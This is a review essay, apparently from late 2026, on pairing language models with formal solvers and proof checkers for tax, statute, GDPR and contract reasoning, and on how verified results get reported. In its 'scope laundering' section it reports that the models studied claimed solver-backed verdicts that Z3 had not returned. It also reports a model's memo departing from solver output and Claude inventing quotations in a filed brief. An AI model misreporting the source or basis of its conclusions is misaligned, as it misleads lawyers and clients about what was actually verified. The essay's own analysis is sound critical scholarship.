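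The number of returns behind these percentages is also unclear. Han and colleagues say the test set has 51 returns, which fits all the 2024 figures. But the 2025 figures without a program are multiples of 2%, which fits 50 returns, and those with a program are multiples of 2.5%, which fits 40. The scores of 66% and 100% would then mean 33 of 50 returns and 40 of 40. Even if GPT-6's program had failed all 11 missing returns, it would have scored 78%, so the improvement is probably real. But the perfect score on 51 returns is from 2024, and Han and colleagues report no results without a program for that year. If the 40 returns are a random sample, a perfect score on them is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

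Repair and testing were not fully separate either. The repair instructions include a note that the reference program often rounds to whole dollars only when it detects an input from TaxCalcBench, a condition found in no tax law. The model may not have seen the test returns, but it was given their rounding convention, and a one-dollar difference can decide whether a return counts as correct.

The 51 test returns also reach nearly every cell but only about 73% of the branches, the alternative paths that the program takes for different taxpayers. A mistake in an untested branch would not affect the score.

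Han and colleagues looked for such mistakes by sampling 50 cells and comparing Opus 5.5's code for each with a reference version. Another AI system, Claude Code, proved that the two versions always agree in 43 cells and found inputs that make them differ in the other seven. Opus 5.5 was wrong in six of these, including the line with the missing colons. In the seventh, the reference version was wrong because it gave qualifying widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000. If Opus 5.5 had made the same mistake, Claude Code could have proved the two versions equivalent even though both were wrong.

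The resulting code is well tested, but no theorem states that it matches the forms' instructions, let alone the tax code. Lean serves here mainly as a programming language. Han and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on a limited set of returns does not establish agreement for every taxpayer. They chose forms because forms need little interpretation. But a form can be wrong, as Form 8824 appears to be in the case Chris Bailey found, and a perfect translation would copy the error.

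Yoshiki Takashima, a co-author, works for the company Pramaana Labs and did part of the research at Yale Law School. Han and colleagues promise to release the code and data on publication, which would let others determine the denominators.

### Tax cases with a solver

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) tested models on 100 cases from SARA, a collection of invented tax problems based on nine sections of the US tax code. In each case the model had to calculate the tax a person owes, to the nearest dollar. It either answered directly or translated the statute and the facts into a Prolog program, which a Prolog engine ran to calculate the answer. If the program failed to run or took longer than ten seconds, the system gave no answer. A stricter version accepted an answer only if two separately generated programs produced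 matching results.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, one program | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3, two programs that agree | 65 | 9 | 26 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, one program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, two programs that agree | 31 | 5 | 64 |
| GPT-5, program for the facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 |

Prolog helped o3, but GPT-5 gave many fewer correct answers with it, mostly because more of its programs failed to run or gave no usable result. In the last row, people had already translated the statute, and the model translated only the facts, with five similar solved cases as examples. GPT-4.1, a model built for quick answers rather than long reasoning, got 87 cases right with this help, compared with 39 with one program and no such help. The statute seems to have been harder to translate than the facts, although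 the examples must have helped too.

The size of the errors matters as well as their number. Jurayj and colleagues estimated what an insurer of these systems would pay, counting $270 for each unanswered case, the full amount of any overpayment and a 20% penalty on large underpayments. The average cost per case was $6,432 for o3's direct answers and $47 for the programs it wrote. For GPT-5 with the translated statutes, it was about $16, compared with the average of $270 that Americans spend to file a return. The estimates come from 100 artificial cases and include no cost for small underpayments. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

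SARA also leaves out much of what makes statutes hard. Its creators edited the nine sections to make them self-contained and unambiguous, so a model doesn't have to find a definition in a regulation or choose between two readings. The correct answers come from the creators' own Prolog translation.

### Who wrote the answer key?

When the same person writes both the reference translation and the answers, they will tend to reward models that share their reading of the law. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) finds this practice throughout research on turning statutes into code. Bae's survey includes Lorenzo and colleagues (2025), who used language models to translate statutes into Catala.

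Bae instead compares programs with what happened in practice. Korean law gives small and medium enterprises certain benefits, and listed companies state in every annual report whether they qualify. These reports provided 10,901 answers that did not depend on Bae's reading of the law. A rule Bae wrote by hand agreed with 83–86% of them at first. A transitional provision at the end of an amending decree let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018, even if they exceeded the new limits. Adding this provision to the rule raised agreement to 89–90%.

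After that date, the provision has two defensible readings, one that gives the firms a further three-year grace period and Bae's, which doesn't. The two readings lead to different results in 189 annual reports, and 130 of those support Bae's reading. A program that used the other reading would have lost marks on all 189 if it had been graded only against Bae's rule.

Four language models also wrote rules for this task. In Bae's exploratory analysis, giving a model the right provisions improved its agreement with the company reports less than its agreement with Bae's own rule. Bae notes that this results partly from the study's design. The reports can also be wrong, because a company can misstate its status and a whole industry can misread a decree. They are good evidence of how people apply the law, but a court may still find that people apply it incorrectly.

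### Data protection law with human review

Most legal rules have no large set of recorded outcomes, so people have to judge the translation directly. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues did this for the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026). One model agent writes a short scenario with a yes-or-no question, a rule with conditions and exceptions, and a list of facts. Four other agents score the scenario, the syntax, the logic and the legal accuracy from 0 to 100. The first agent revises its work until the average score passes 70, and then human reviewers examine it.

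Filtering samples by their average score is a weak check on legal accuracy. A sample that scores 95 each on the scenario, the syntax and the logic but zero on the law averages 71 and passes. Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold fairly low because they expected human reviewers to correct the remaining errors, so the quality of the result depends heavily on those reviewers.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the models handled explicit triggers well, such as a request that gives rise to a right. The models did worse with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and violations that involve failing to act, and they confused procedural safeguards with the rights themselves. The researchers attribute these failures to how the models represented the law rather than to faulty logic.

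Such a mistake could arise with direct marketing. Under the GDPR, people can object to several uses of their data, and a company may sometimes continue if it has compelling legitimate grounds. But if someone objects to direct marketing, the company has to stop, whatever its grounds. A model that applied the exception to every objection would produce a rule that runs without errors but is wrong about marketing. Omissions are also difficult, because the program treats a fact missing from its list as not established. By default, it can't distinguish a company that never reported a data breach from one whose report the scenario didn't mention.

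### Comparing several translations

Human review is slow, and several groups have looked for automatic ways to catch mistranslations. One method is to translate the same text several times and have a solver compare the results. Amazon Web Services does this in Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a commercial service for checking a chatbot's answers against a company's policies. Its developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

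ARc first translates the policy into logic, and experts can correct the result. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver checks whether the translations support one another, and by default all three must. It then checks whether the policy and the premises together imply the conclusion.

In An and colleagues' example, a park charges less in the low season and gives seniors a discount. Visitors can also buy credits that cost 60 cents and count for a dollar each, but using them reduces the senior discount. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. The ordinary price is $35.75, but the solver finds that a visitor who buys 15 credits pays only $35.34, including tax. Two Claude models from 2025 had accepted the chatbot's answer.

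ARc approves an answer only if the answer follows from the policy. It rejects an answer if either the answer or its premises contradict the policy. It gives no verdict if the text is too long, the three translations disagree, or the policy's vocabulary can't express the answer. Otherwise, if the result depends on facts missing from the conversation, it returns one scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong.

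An and colleagues report "soundness" of over 99%, by which they mean the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. In logic, a sound checker never accepts a conclusion that does not follow. Under An and colleagues' definition, a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. Their table covers 1,689 decisions, of which 1,131 should have ended in approval.

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | "Soundness" |
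|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges must agree, no logic | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |

ARc approved only 15% of the answers it should have approved, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong, compared with about one in 13 for the three judges that used no formal logic. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. Because each of the 563 test questions was run through the system three times, the ten remaining wrong approvals may come from as few as four questions.

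An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval can do serious harm, while a refusal only sends the question to a human or back to the chatbot to try again. That is reasonable for a company with thousands of customer conversations a day, but a lawyer who relies on one approved conclusion will care more about the one in 18.

No human corrected the policies in this test. In a smaller test on an airline's refund policy, experts spent several hours revising the translation. Correct approvals then rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong ones fell from two to none. The experts had to settle questions that the text left open, such as whether passengers can claim a refund for a five-hour delay if they took the flight anyway. About two thirds of the test questions were available during the revision, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

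### Translating there and back

The other automatic method is the round-trip check, in which a model translates a rule into logic and then back into English. Heydari and Leowald would have a model compare this back-translation with the statute. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a second formalisation, so that a solver can make the comparison. The model translates the back-translation into logic again, doing each step without any memory of the others. The solver, Z3, then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent, and if they aren't, it can return a case in which they differ.

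When the formulas differ, a model looks for the first wrong step and has that step redone using an explanation of the error. The system tries this up to three times. Amrollahi and colleagues tested it on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

No correct formalisations were available for comparison, so a smaller language model estimated whether each rule and its back-translation imply each other. Rules that still failed the solver's check after repair showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. Passing the check is therefore some evidence that a rule kept its meaning, but these ratios don't show how many of the rules that passed were correct.

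Targeted repair worked best when Claude diagnosed the error. GPT-5.2's diagnoses were unreliable, and using Claude for that step alone restored the advantage of targeted repair. A wrong diagnosis could waste an attempt or let an incorrect formula pass the check. For example, if the first formula misstates the statute but the model attributes the mismatch to the back-translation, the system would rewrite the English until the two formulas agree.

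Amrollahi and colleagues are right that agreement between the formulas isn't sufficient for a faithful translation, since both formulas can agree and still misstate the law. They also call agreement necessary, but that isn't strictly true, because a correct first formula can fail the check if a later step goes wrong.

### Errors that every translation shares

Section 121 requires a seller to have lived in a home for two years, which a separate regulation counts as 730 days. A seller who lived in the house from 1 March 2023 to 27 February 2025 was there for exactly 730 days. That satisfies the regulation but is one day short of two calendar years, because 2024 was a leap year.

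Three models that receive only section 121 might all translate "two years" as "two calendar years". Their formulas would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the error. A round-trip check would also miss it, because the back-translation would contain the words "two years", as the statute does, and the second formula would match the first. A careful reader comparing the English sentences would find no difference either, because the definition of "two years" is in another document.

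Agreement between translations is convincing only to the extent that the translators make different mistakes. If three translators each get 10% of provisions wrong, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.1% of provisions. But if half of each translator's errors come from a shared source, such as a missing definition, all three will be wrong on at least 5%.

Jurayj and colleagues' results suggest that shared errors are common in practice. One program written by o3 gave a wrong answer in 15 of 100 cases. If errors were independent, two programs would both be wrong in only two or three cases and would seldom give the same wrong amount, but two programs gave the same wrong amount in nine. Combining different methods can help. When GPT-4.1's direct answer had to match the answer from a program that used the hand-translated statutes, the system gave 47 right answers and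 no wrong ones, but left 53 cases unanswered. Requiring two programs of that kind to match gave 81 right answers and five wrong ones.

According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of translation from ordinary language into logic, checking whether a translation preserves the meaning of the original text is an open problem. Solvers can rigorously check part of this, such as whether rules contradict each other, while a language model can be used to check the whole meaning, but with no guarantee that its assessment is correct.

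### Why long arguments are harder

If each of 40 steps in an argument has a 98% chance of being translated correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are correct is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. A 95% chance for the whole argument would require about 99.87% accuracy on each step.

Errors were linked to length in both tax experiments. Longer SARA cases were more likely to go wrong, and the GPT-5.5 errors that Han and colleagues analysed were concentrated in long chains of calculation, which can run to 30 steps. A single wrong step can make a whole return wrong. GPT-5.5's repaired program for 2024 got 91.4% of cells right but only 35.3% of returns, mainly because it miscalculated line 35a, the refund, on every return that had one.

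That example also shows why the 45% is only a rough guide. A model that misunderstands a defined term will probably do so wherever the term appears, and difficult passages produce more errors than easy ones, so some arguments contain many errors and others none. With 98% accuracy at each step, the chance that all 40 steps are right could range from 20%, if no argument contains more than one error, to 98%, if all the errors fall in the same 2% of arguments.

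The tax results suggest that errors cluster. After cell-by-cell repair, Claude Fable 5.1's program for 2025 got 95.2% of cells and 72.5% of returns right. If errors were independent, those figures would imply only six or seven cells per return, but the generated code for the main federal form alone has 76. Long arguments may therefore be right more often than the simple calculation suggests. But if a model repeats a misreading throughout an argument, it's likely to repeat it in a second translation too, so comparing the two translations would not reveal it. A reviewer with little time should therefore check the definitions first.

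## Does a valid proof show that the written argument is right?

Even if a reviewer has confirmed that the definitions and rules in the formalisation match the law, the prose that the client or judge reads can differ from the proof. Written arguments leave out premises that a proof has to state, and a description of the finished proof may drop a condition or make the result sound weaker or stronger than it is.

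### Premises that prose leaves out

The buyer's lawyer in the German letterbox case might write: "The buyer put the withdrawal in the seller's letterbox on the last day of the period, so it was in time." Few readers would stumble over this sentence. A checker rejects it, because nothing connects a letter in the box with a declaration that has reached the seller. Any of these premises would close the gap:

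- A letter reaches the addressee on the day it enters the box. (Germany's Federal Labour Court has rejected this rule.)
- People in the seller's town commonly check their letterboxes just before midnight. (This is a claim about local habits, and probably false.)
- The contract counts a letter as received once it is in the box. (Anyone can check this by reading the contract.)

The sentence doesn't show which premise the lawyer had in mind. If a language model chooses one while translating, the proof may support an argument that the lawyer never made and wouldn't defend.

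A system that is free to add premises can make any argument valid, however bad. If the stated premises are P and the conclusion is C, it only has to add "if P then C". The verdict "valid" therefore means little until the reader sees which premises the system added.

### Contract clauses under a strict reading

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) examined how often ordinary legal inferences depend on such additions. They used ContractNLI, a dataset drawn from 607 non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a passage from a contract with a statement about it. The label is "entailment" if the passage supports the statement, "contradiction" if it rules the statement out, and "neutral" otherwise.

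The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts. Wang and colleagues replaced them with labels based on a solver's definitions. Under these definitions, a passage entails a statement only if the statement validly follows from it, and contradicts the statement only if the two cannot both be true.

For example, one contract says that the recipient may use confidential information solely for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. On the strict definition, the label is neutral for the claim that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement, even though the claim seems to follow. The agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

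| Original label | Strict label | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 71 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 18 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 14 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 4 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 1 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 1 |

The final totals are 153 entailments, 52 contradictions and 295 neutral items. Working backwards from these totals gives 210 original entailments, about a third of which became neutral.

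Wang and colleagues write that they relabelled 400 examples, but the final labels add up to 500. They then wrote new versions of some neutral statements, adding the missing information so that the label became entailment or contradiction, which brought the dataset to 610 examples. The increase from 500 to 610 is consistent with the 48% they report for the largest class, since 295 of the 610 examples are neutral. The figure of 400 remains unexplained. If the other 100 examples kept their old labels, more than a third of the entailments that the annotators examined became neutral.

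Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and a logician settled the rest. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.627, which implies that they would have agreed on about 49% of the labels by chance, and that their actual agreement was 63% of the way from there to full agreement. They disagreed mostly about whether an item was an entailment or neutral, that is, whether the inference needed a further assumption.

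The published examples show why this is difficult. In one, a clause about "the Recipient" is labelled as entailing a statement about the "Receiving Party", which allows the reader to assume that the two terms refer to the same party. In another, a clause covering all information disclosed, "regardless of the way or form", is paired with the statement that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. Wang and colleagues label this pair neutral because the reader would have to assume that speech is a form of disclosure. Most contract lawyers would probably accept both assumptions readily. The 71 changed labels therefore depend partly on which assumptions these annotators allowed.

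### When the model judges its own formulas

Wang and colleagues also tested how well five language models assign the strict labels. In the simplest test, a model read the annotators' guidelines and the two texts and chose a label. In the formal tests, the model first translated both texts into logical formulas. Then either the same model judged the formulas, or Z3 did, using Python code the model had written. The last column below shows how often that code still failed after three rounds of correction. Each failure counts as a wrong answer for Z3.

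| Model | Text only | Model judges formulas | Z3 judges formulas | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. All five models were more accurate with formulas than with the same long prompt without them, but DeepSeek and GPT were slightly less accurate with formulas than with the simple prompt. Z3 scored below 48% with the formulas from DeepSeek or Llama, while labelling everything "neutral" would have scored 48%.

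Much of Z3's poor performance came from unusable code written by GPT. When the code worked, Z3 was correct about 64% of the time, almost as often as GPT itself.

The 74.5% figure for Claude is doubtful. It implies errors in 25.5% of cases, but a separate breakdown of Z3's errors by type totals only 12.0% for Claude, and there was no unusable code to explain the difference. For DeepSeek, GPT and Qwen, the two sets of figures match to within about half a percentage point. If the breakdown is correct for Claude too, Z3 was right in 88% of cases and did better than Claude's own judgement.

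The formulas could also contain premises that were not in the contract. The models were instructed to write out the assumptions that a contract relies on. One clause only required each party to return materials on request, but a model added permissions, further duties to return things, and clauses that stay in force after the agreement ends. Z3 handles these additions like any other premise.

### Scope laundering

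The models were told to reach their verdicts by running the solver, but in many cases a model reported entailment or contradiction when Z3 returned "neutral" for the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", meaning that the model reasons informally but presents its verdict as the result of formal reasoning. All five models did it, at rates from 15.3% for GPT to 52.5% for Qwen. Qwen's rate is 28.6% when invalid inputs are excluded.

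It is unclear what these are percentages of. They can't be shares of all the examples if "invalid inputs" means the 15.6% of cases in which Qwen's code never worked, because leaving those out could not bring the 52.5% below about 37%. The measure also compares only verdicts, not how a model reached them, so it would count a slip in careful work through the formulas as laundering but miss a guess that happened to match Z3. The rates are good evidence that a model's claim to have used a solver is unreliable, but they don't show how often a legal memorandum would contain a false one.

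A language model's verdict can be correct even when it is falsely presented as Z3's. If the translation into formulas omits a condition in the contract, Z3 may return "neutral" while a model that has read the contract gives the right answer. The lawyer then gets a correct verdict but is misled about where it came from, and has no warning that the formulas are incomplete.

Wang and colleagues describe two other kinds of failure. "Program synthesis failures" are mistakes in the code for Z3, such as mixing Python with the solver's own input language. In "implicit constraint blindness", the model overlooks something in the formulas and so misses an entailment or contradiction that Z3 correctly finds. This might happen when a formula expresses "every disclosure needs consent" as "there is no disclosure without consent". Implicit constraint blindness was much rarer, ranging from 0.7% for GPT to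 4.4% for Claude.

Software can run the solver and print its output directly, which prevents the language model from misreporting the verdict. Heydari and Leowald's kernel, which is separate from the language model, works this way. The memorandum that describes the verdict could still misrepresent it.

### Two reports of one proof

In the letterbox case, the solver proved that the buyer withdrew in time, given the counting rules and the premise that the declaration reached the seller on 2 March. A lawyer could report the proof like this:

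> The last day to withdraw was 2 March 2026. A computer-checked proof confirms this date and that the buyer withdrew in time if the letter reached the seller that day. We have assumed that it did, but the buyer put it in the letterbox late in the evening, and a court may well hold that it arrived only the next morning, which would be too late.

Or like this:

> The buyer withdrew in time. Under sections 187, 188 and 193 of the Civil Code, the period ran until 2 March 2026, and the buyer delivered the written withdrawal to the seller's letterbox on that day. We have formally verified the argument, and an exhaustive search found no counterexample.

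Almost everything in the version that hides the assumption is true. Only the unconditional claim that the buyer withdrew in time goes beyond the proof. The period ran until 2 March, and the letter was in the box that day. The solver found no counterexample, but only because "*r* = 61" was among its premises. The word "delivered" hides the disputed step because it can mean either putting a letter in a box or getting it to its addressee. The paragraph also leaves out the hour, which might have prompted a reader to ask when the letter arrived. A sceptical reader who reran the proof would find no error in it.

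Reports can misstate other results too.

| What the program established | What the memorandum reports | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The claim fails on every listed reading of the statute. | The claim faces some difficulties of interpretation. | too weak |
| If the letter arrived on 3 March, the solver cannot derive that the withdrawal was in time. | The withdrawal was provably late. | too strong |
| The analysis covers all five *Lopez* factors in the right order. | The Commerce Clause analysis is verified. | too strong |

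Understatement may look like professional caution, but it can be expensive for a client who would have dropped a hopeless claim.

### An explanation written after the proof

In Heydari and Leowald's design, the explanation is written last, so fluent writing cannot make the kernel accept a bad step. They also promise that "nothing that fails verification reaches the final output", but for a client the final output is the memorandum, which the kernel never checks.

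The model writes from the kernel's proof trace. In the letterbox case, "2 March 2026" would appear there twice, once as the last day for withdrawing, which the kernel derived from the counting rules, and once as the day the letter reached the seller, which somebody typed in. If the trace presents both dates as verified, the model cannot distinguish the derived date from the typed one, and even a faithful summary would mislead.

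The trace could mark each value as "derived" or "assumed". This would fit Heydari and Leowald's definition of a trustworthy system, which must explicitly identify where somebody exercised judgement. The model could still omit the marks from its explanation. In L4L, the system for Chinese criminal law, the model that wrote the verdict departed from the solver's results in about one case in twenty, although it had received them.

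### What persuasive prose adds

A brief is meant to persuade, but much of what makes it persuasive has no counterpart in a proof and can change without changing the theorem. For example, the buyer's lawyer can spend a page on the calendar, which nobody disputes, and half a sentence on receipt. The lawyer can also write "within the period" where the seller's lawyer would write "in the last hour of the last day", or cite the Civil Code at length and leave out the Federal Labour Court's decision about letterboxes.

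Some of this is legitimate, because the court has to decide whether to accept the premise about receipt, and the buyer's lawyer has to give it reasons to. But a reader who sees that the solver has proved the calculation may also become more confident in the claim about receipt, which the solver hasn't proved.

Language models are good at persuasive writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, most of them about political issues. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters.

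The advantage seems to come from the number of claims. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also bad at noticing errors. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

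A judge is better protected than the people in these experiments, because the other side files its own brief and the judge can look up doubtful statements. A client who reads a memorandum alone is in much the same position as the participants. The effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a client may decide within days whether to sue. If much of the persuasion comes from the number of claims, a memorandum with one proved statement and thirty unproved ones could make a strong impression.

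Judges may use language models as well. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a good judge must be open to persuasion without letting the more skilful advocate win regardless of the merits. They had models of varying ability argue each side of 15 appeals on which the judges had split, and measured how much model judges' decisions depended on the advocate. Researchers could adapt this design to verified arguments by keeping the proof fixed, varying the memorandum, and recording how often readers accept the disputed premise.

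### Do people trust a "verified" label?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether lawyers, judges or clients trust a legal text more when it is labelled "formally verified". The closest evidence comes from finance. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. Some participants had a human adviser, and the rest had a program. Of those with a program, some read nothing about its quality, some read that a well-known testing agency had certified it, and some read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly.

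| Average response | No information | Certified | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the program (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Amount invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Feeling of knowing how the program works (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |

Only the differences in the last row were statistically significant. The experiment used imaginary money and may have been too small to detect weak effects, but it does not support the idea that the label alone makes people trust a system. The label did make participants feel they understood the program better, though it gave very little information about how the program works.

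The experiment's description also claimed more than a realistic proof would establish. Tausch and colleagues say one could prove, for example, that cautious clients always receive a low-risk portfolio. But participants read that there were "formal guarantees for its correct functioning", which a layperson could easily take to cover the quality of the investments.

Other studies suggest that readers' trust may depend on who did the checking and how much of it they can see. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examined AI-written university study materials that carried an "expert-verified" label. Students relied on the label instead of checking the material themselves, and their trust rested on a tutor they knew. The paper warns that a label can go on reassuring people after the checking has become cursory, and recommends recording who checked what, and when. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for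 Enhancing Trust* (2025), people trusted generated data more when the tool let them see the source, run a second check and compare results.

More trust is an improvement only if the text is trustworthy. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge data that an AI system had extracted from documents. With explanations written by a language model, people judged the data quickly but were less likely to detect errors. Any design that ends with a model explaining a proof could have the same problem, although neither this study nor the one about study materials tested legal arguments.

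### Tying the prose to the proof

One remedy is to link every sentence to a step in the proof. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for students who write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, and reports a study of it with 23 participants. The system splits the student's text into small statements and translates each one into Lean. When the student clicks on a step, the system shows what the Lean version means in plain English, so the student can check whether the translation matches what they meant before relying on the verdict. Guo and colleagues also designed the system not to repair a flawed argument silently, since the student would then never learn about the flaw.

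A legal version of LeanSide would need a separate colour for assumptions. LeanSide marks verified claims green and failed ones yellow, but it also marks every assumption green, because a student may assume anything. In the letterbox case, the assumption "the letter reached the seller on 2 March" would be green, just like a verified claim.

Links from sentences to proof steps also cannot reveal an omission, because a memorandum that never mentions receipt has no sentence about it to link. The program therefore also has to check in the other direction, which it can do by extracting the premises that the proof used and requiring a sentence in the memorandum for each. For a long brief, the list might contain hundreds of premises, most of them uncontroversial, such as the number of days in February, and a reader could easily miss the one that matters.

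To shorten the list, Wang and colleagues propose that when a conclusion does not follow from a contract, the solver should search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle whether the conclusion holds. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept them. If the buyer's lawyer left out the premise about receipt, the solver would return "the declaration reached the seller by 2 March" as the missing assumption, and the lawyer would know what evidence to look for. Wang and colleagues haven't tested the idea. The solver would also need a list of candidate assumptions, because otherwise it could always return the conclusion itself.

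The most direct remedy is to formalise the finished memorandum and compare it with the theorem. This is like a round-trip check that starts from the text the client will read. The memorandum overstates the result if the theorem doesn't imply its conclusion, and understates the result if its conclusion doesn't imply the theorem. Let R mean "the declaration reached the seller on 2 March" and T mean "the buyer withdrew in time", and take the dates and counting rules as given.

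```
Theorem:                                if R then T
Report that states the assumption:      if R then T    (same claim)
Report that hides the assumption:       T              (too strong: fails if R and T are both false)
```

The comparison exposes the misleading report only if the translation distinguishes delivery to the letterbox from receipt. A model might translate "delivered the written withdrawal to the seller's letterbox on that day" as R. The misleading report would then become "R, and if R then T, so T", which is a valid argument, and the comparison would not expose the error. The translation would have assumed, as a trusting reader does, that delivery to the letterbox counts as receipt. To prevent this, a lawyer could require separate terms for the event and its legal classification, but would first have to notice that they differ.

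Mistakes in the translation would also cause false alarms. Amazon's ARc failed to approve most of the answers it should have approved. A comparison that strict would leave lawyers checking most of the memorandum by hand, and they might start to ignore the warnings.

An easier option is to have an ordinary program print the most important sentence, the theorem, in fixed wording and let the language model write the rest of the memorandum around it. In the letterbox case, the notice would read: "We have proved that the buyer withdrew in time if the declaration reached the seller on 2 March 2026. We have not proved that it reached the seller on that date." In a brief with dozens of assumptions, somebody would still have to choose which ones to put at the top.

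## Which errors in a generated brief can a proof catch, and what must catch the rest?

Courts have mostly penalised AI-written briefs for bad citations, which a formal proof does not check. In May 2026 Jerry Edwards Jr., a federal judge in Louisiana, found seven quotations in a brief that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyer had used the chatbot Claude to write it. A law clerk had caught other invented quotations in the first draft, so the lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion.

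The best-known count of such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French researcher Damien Charlotin. It mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The total was 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

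The latest figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025, so he seems to have added more than 200 older decisions. Many cases will never enter the database. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many invented citations probably go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions of US state trial courts are hard to find online.

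People without a lawyer account for 60% of the US cases, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Large firms make these mistakes too. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, some of them clerical.

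Specialised research tools reduce the problem but do not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if its cited source did not support it. They ran their tests in 2024, so current tools may do much better.

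### Ten errors and whether a proof catches them

The table lists errors that a language model could make in a brief about the German letterbox case. "Yes" means that the program needs only an accurate translation of the brief's own sentences to catch the error. "If" means that it also needs the right law or precedents in its formalisation.

| Error | Example | Does a proof catch it? | What else could catch it |
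|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The letter arrives on Monday on page 2 and on Tuesday on page 9. | yes | a careful reader |
| Unsupported inference | The letter was in the box on Monday, so it reached the seller on Monday. | yes, unless the translation adds the missing premise | opposing counsel |
| Miscalculated deadline | The brief counts 31 days from 31 January and arrives at 3 March. | if the counting rules are right | a second calculation |
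| Missed exception | The brief stops at Saturday 28 February and ignores the weekend rule. | if the formalisation contains the exception | a specialist lawyer |
| Weak analogy | The brief compares the letter to an e-mail that arrived during office hours. | if it conflicts with precedents in the formalisation | opposing counsel, the judge |
| Invented case | The brief cites a judgment that no court ever gave. | no | a court database |
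| Misquoted or misrepresented case | The brief says the Federal Labour Court approved the 17:00 rule. | no | a text comparison for quotations, a lawyer for paraphrases |
| Overruled case | The brief relies on the lower court's judgment, which the Federal Labour Court set aside. | no | a citation service |
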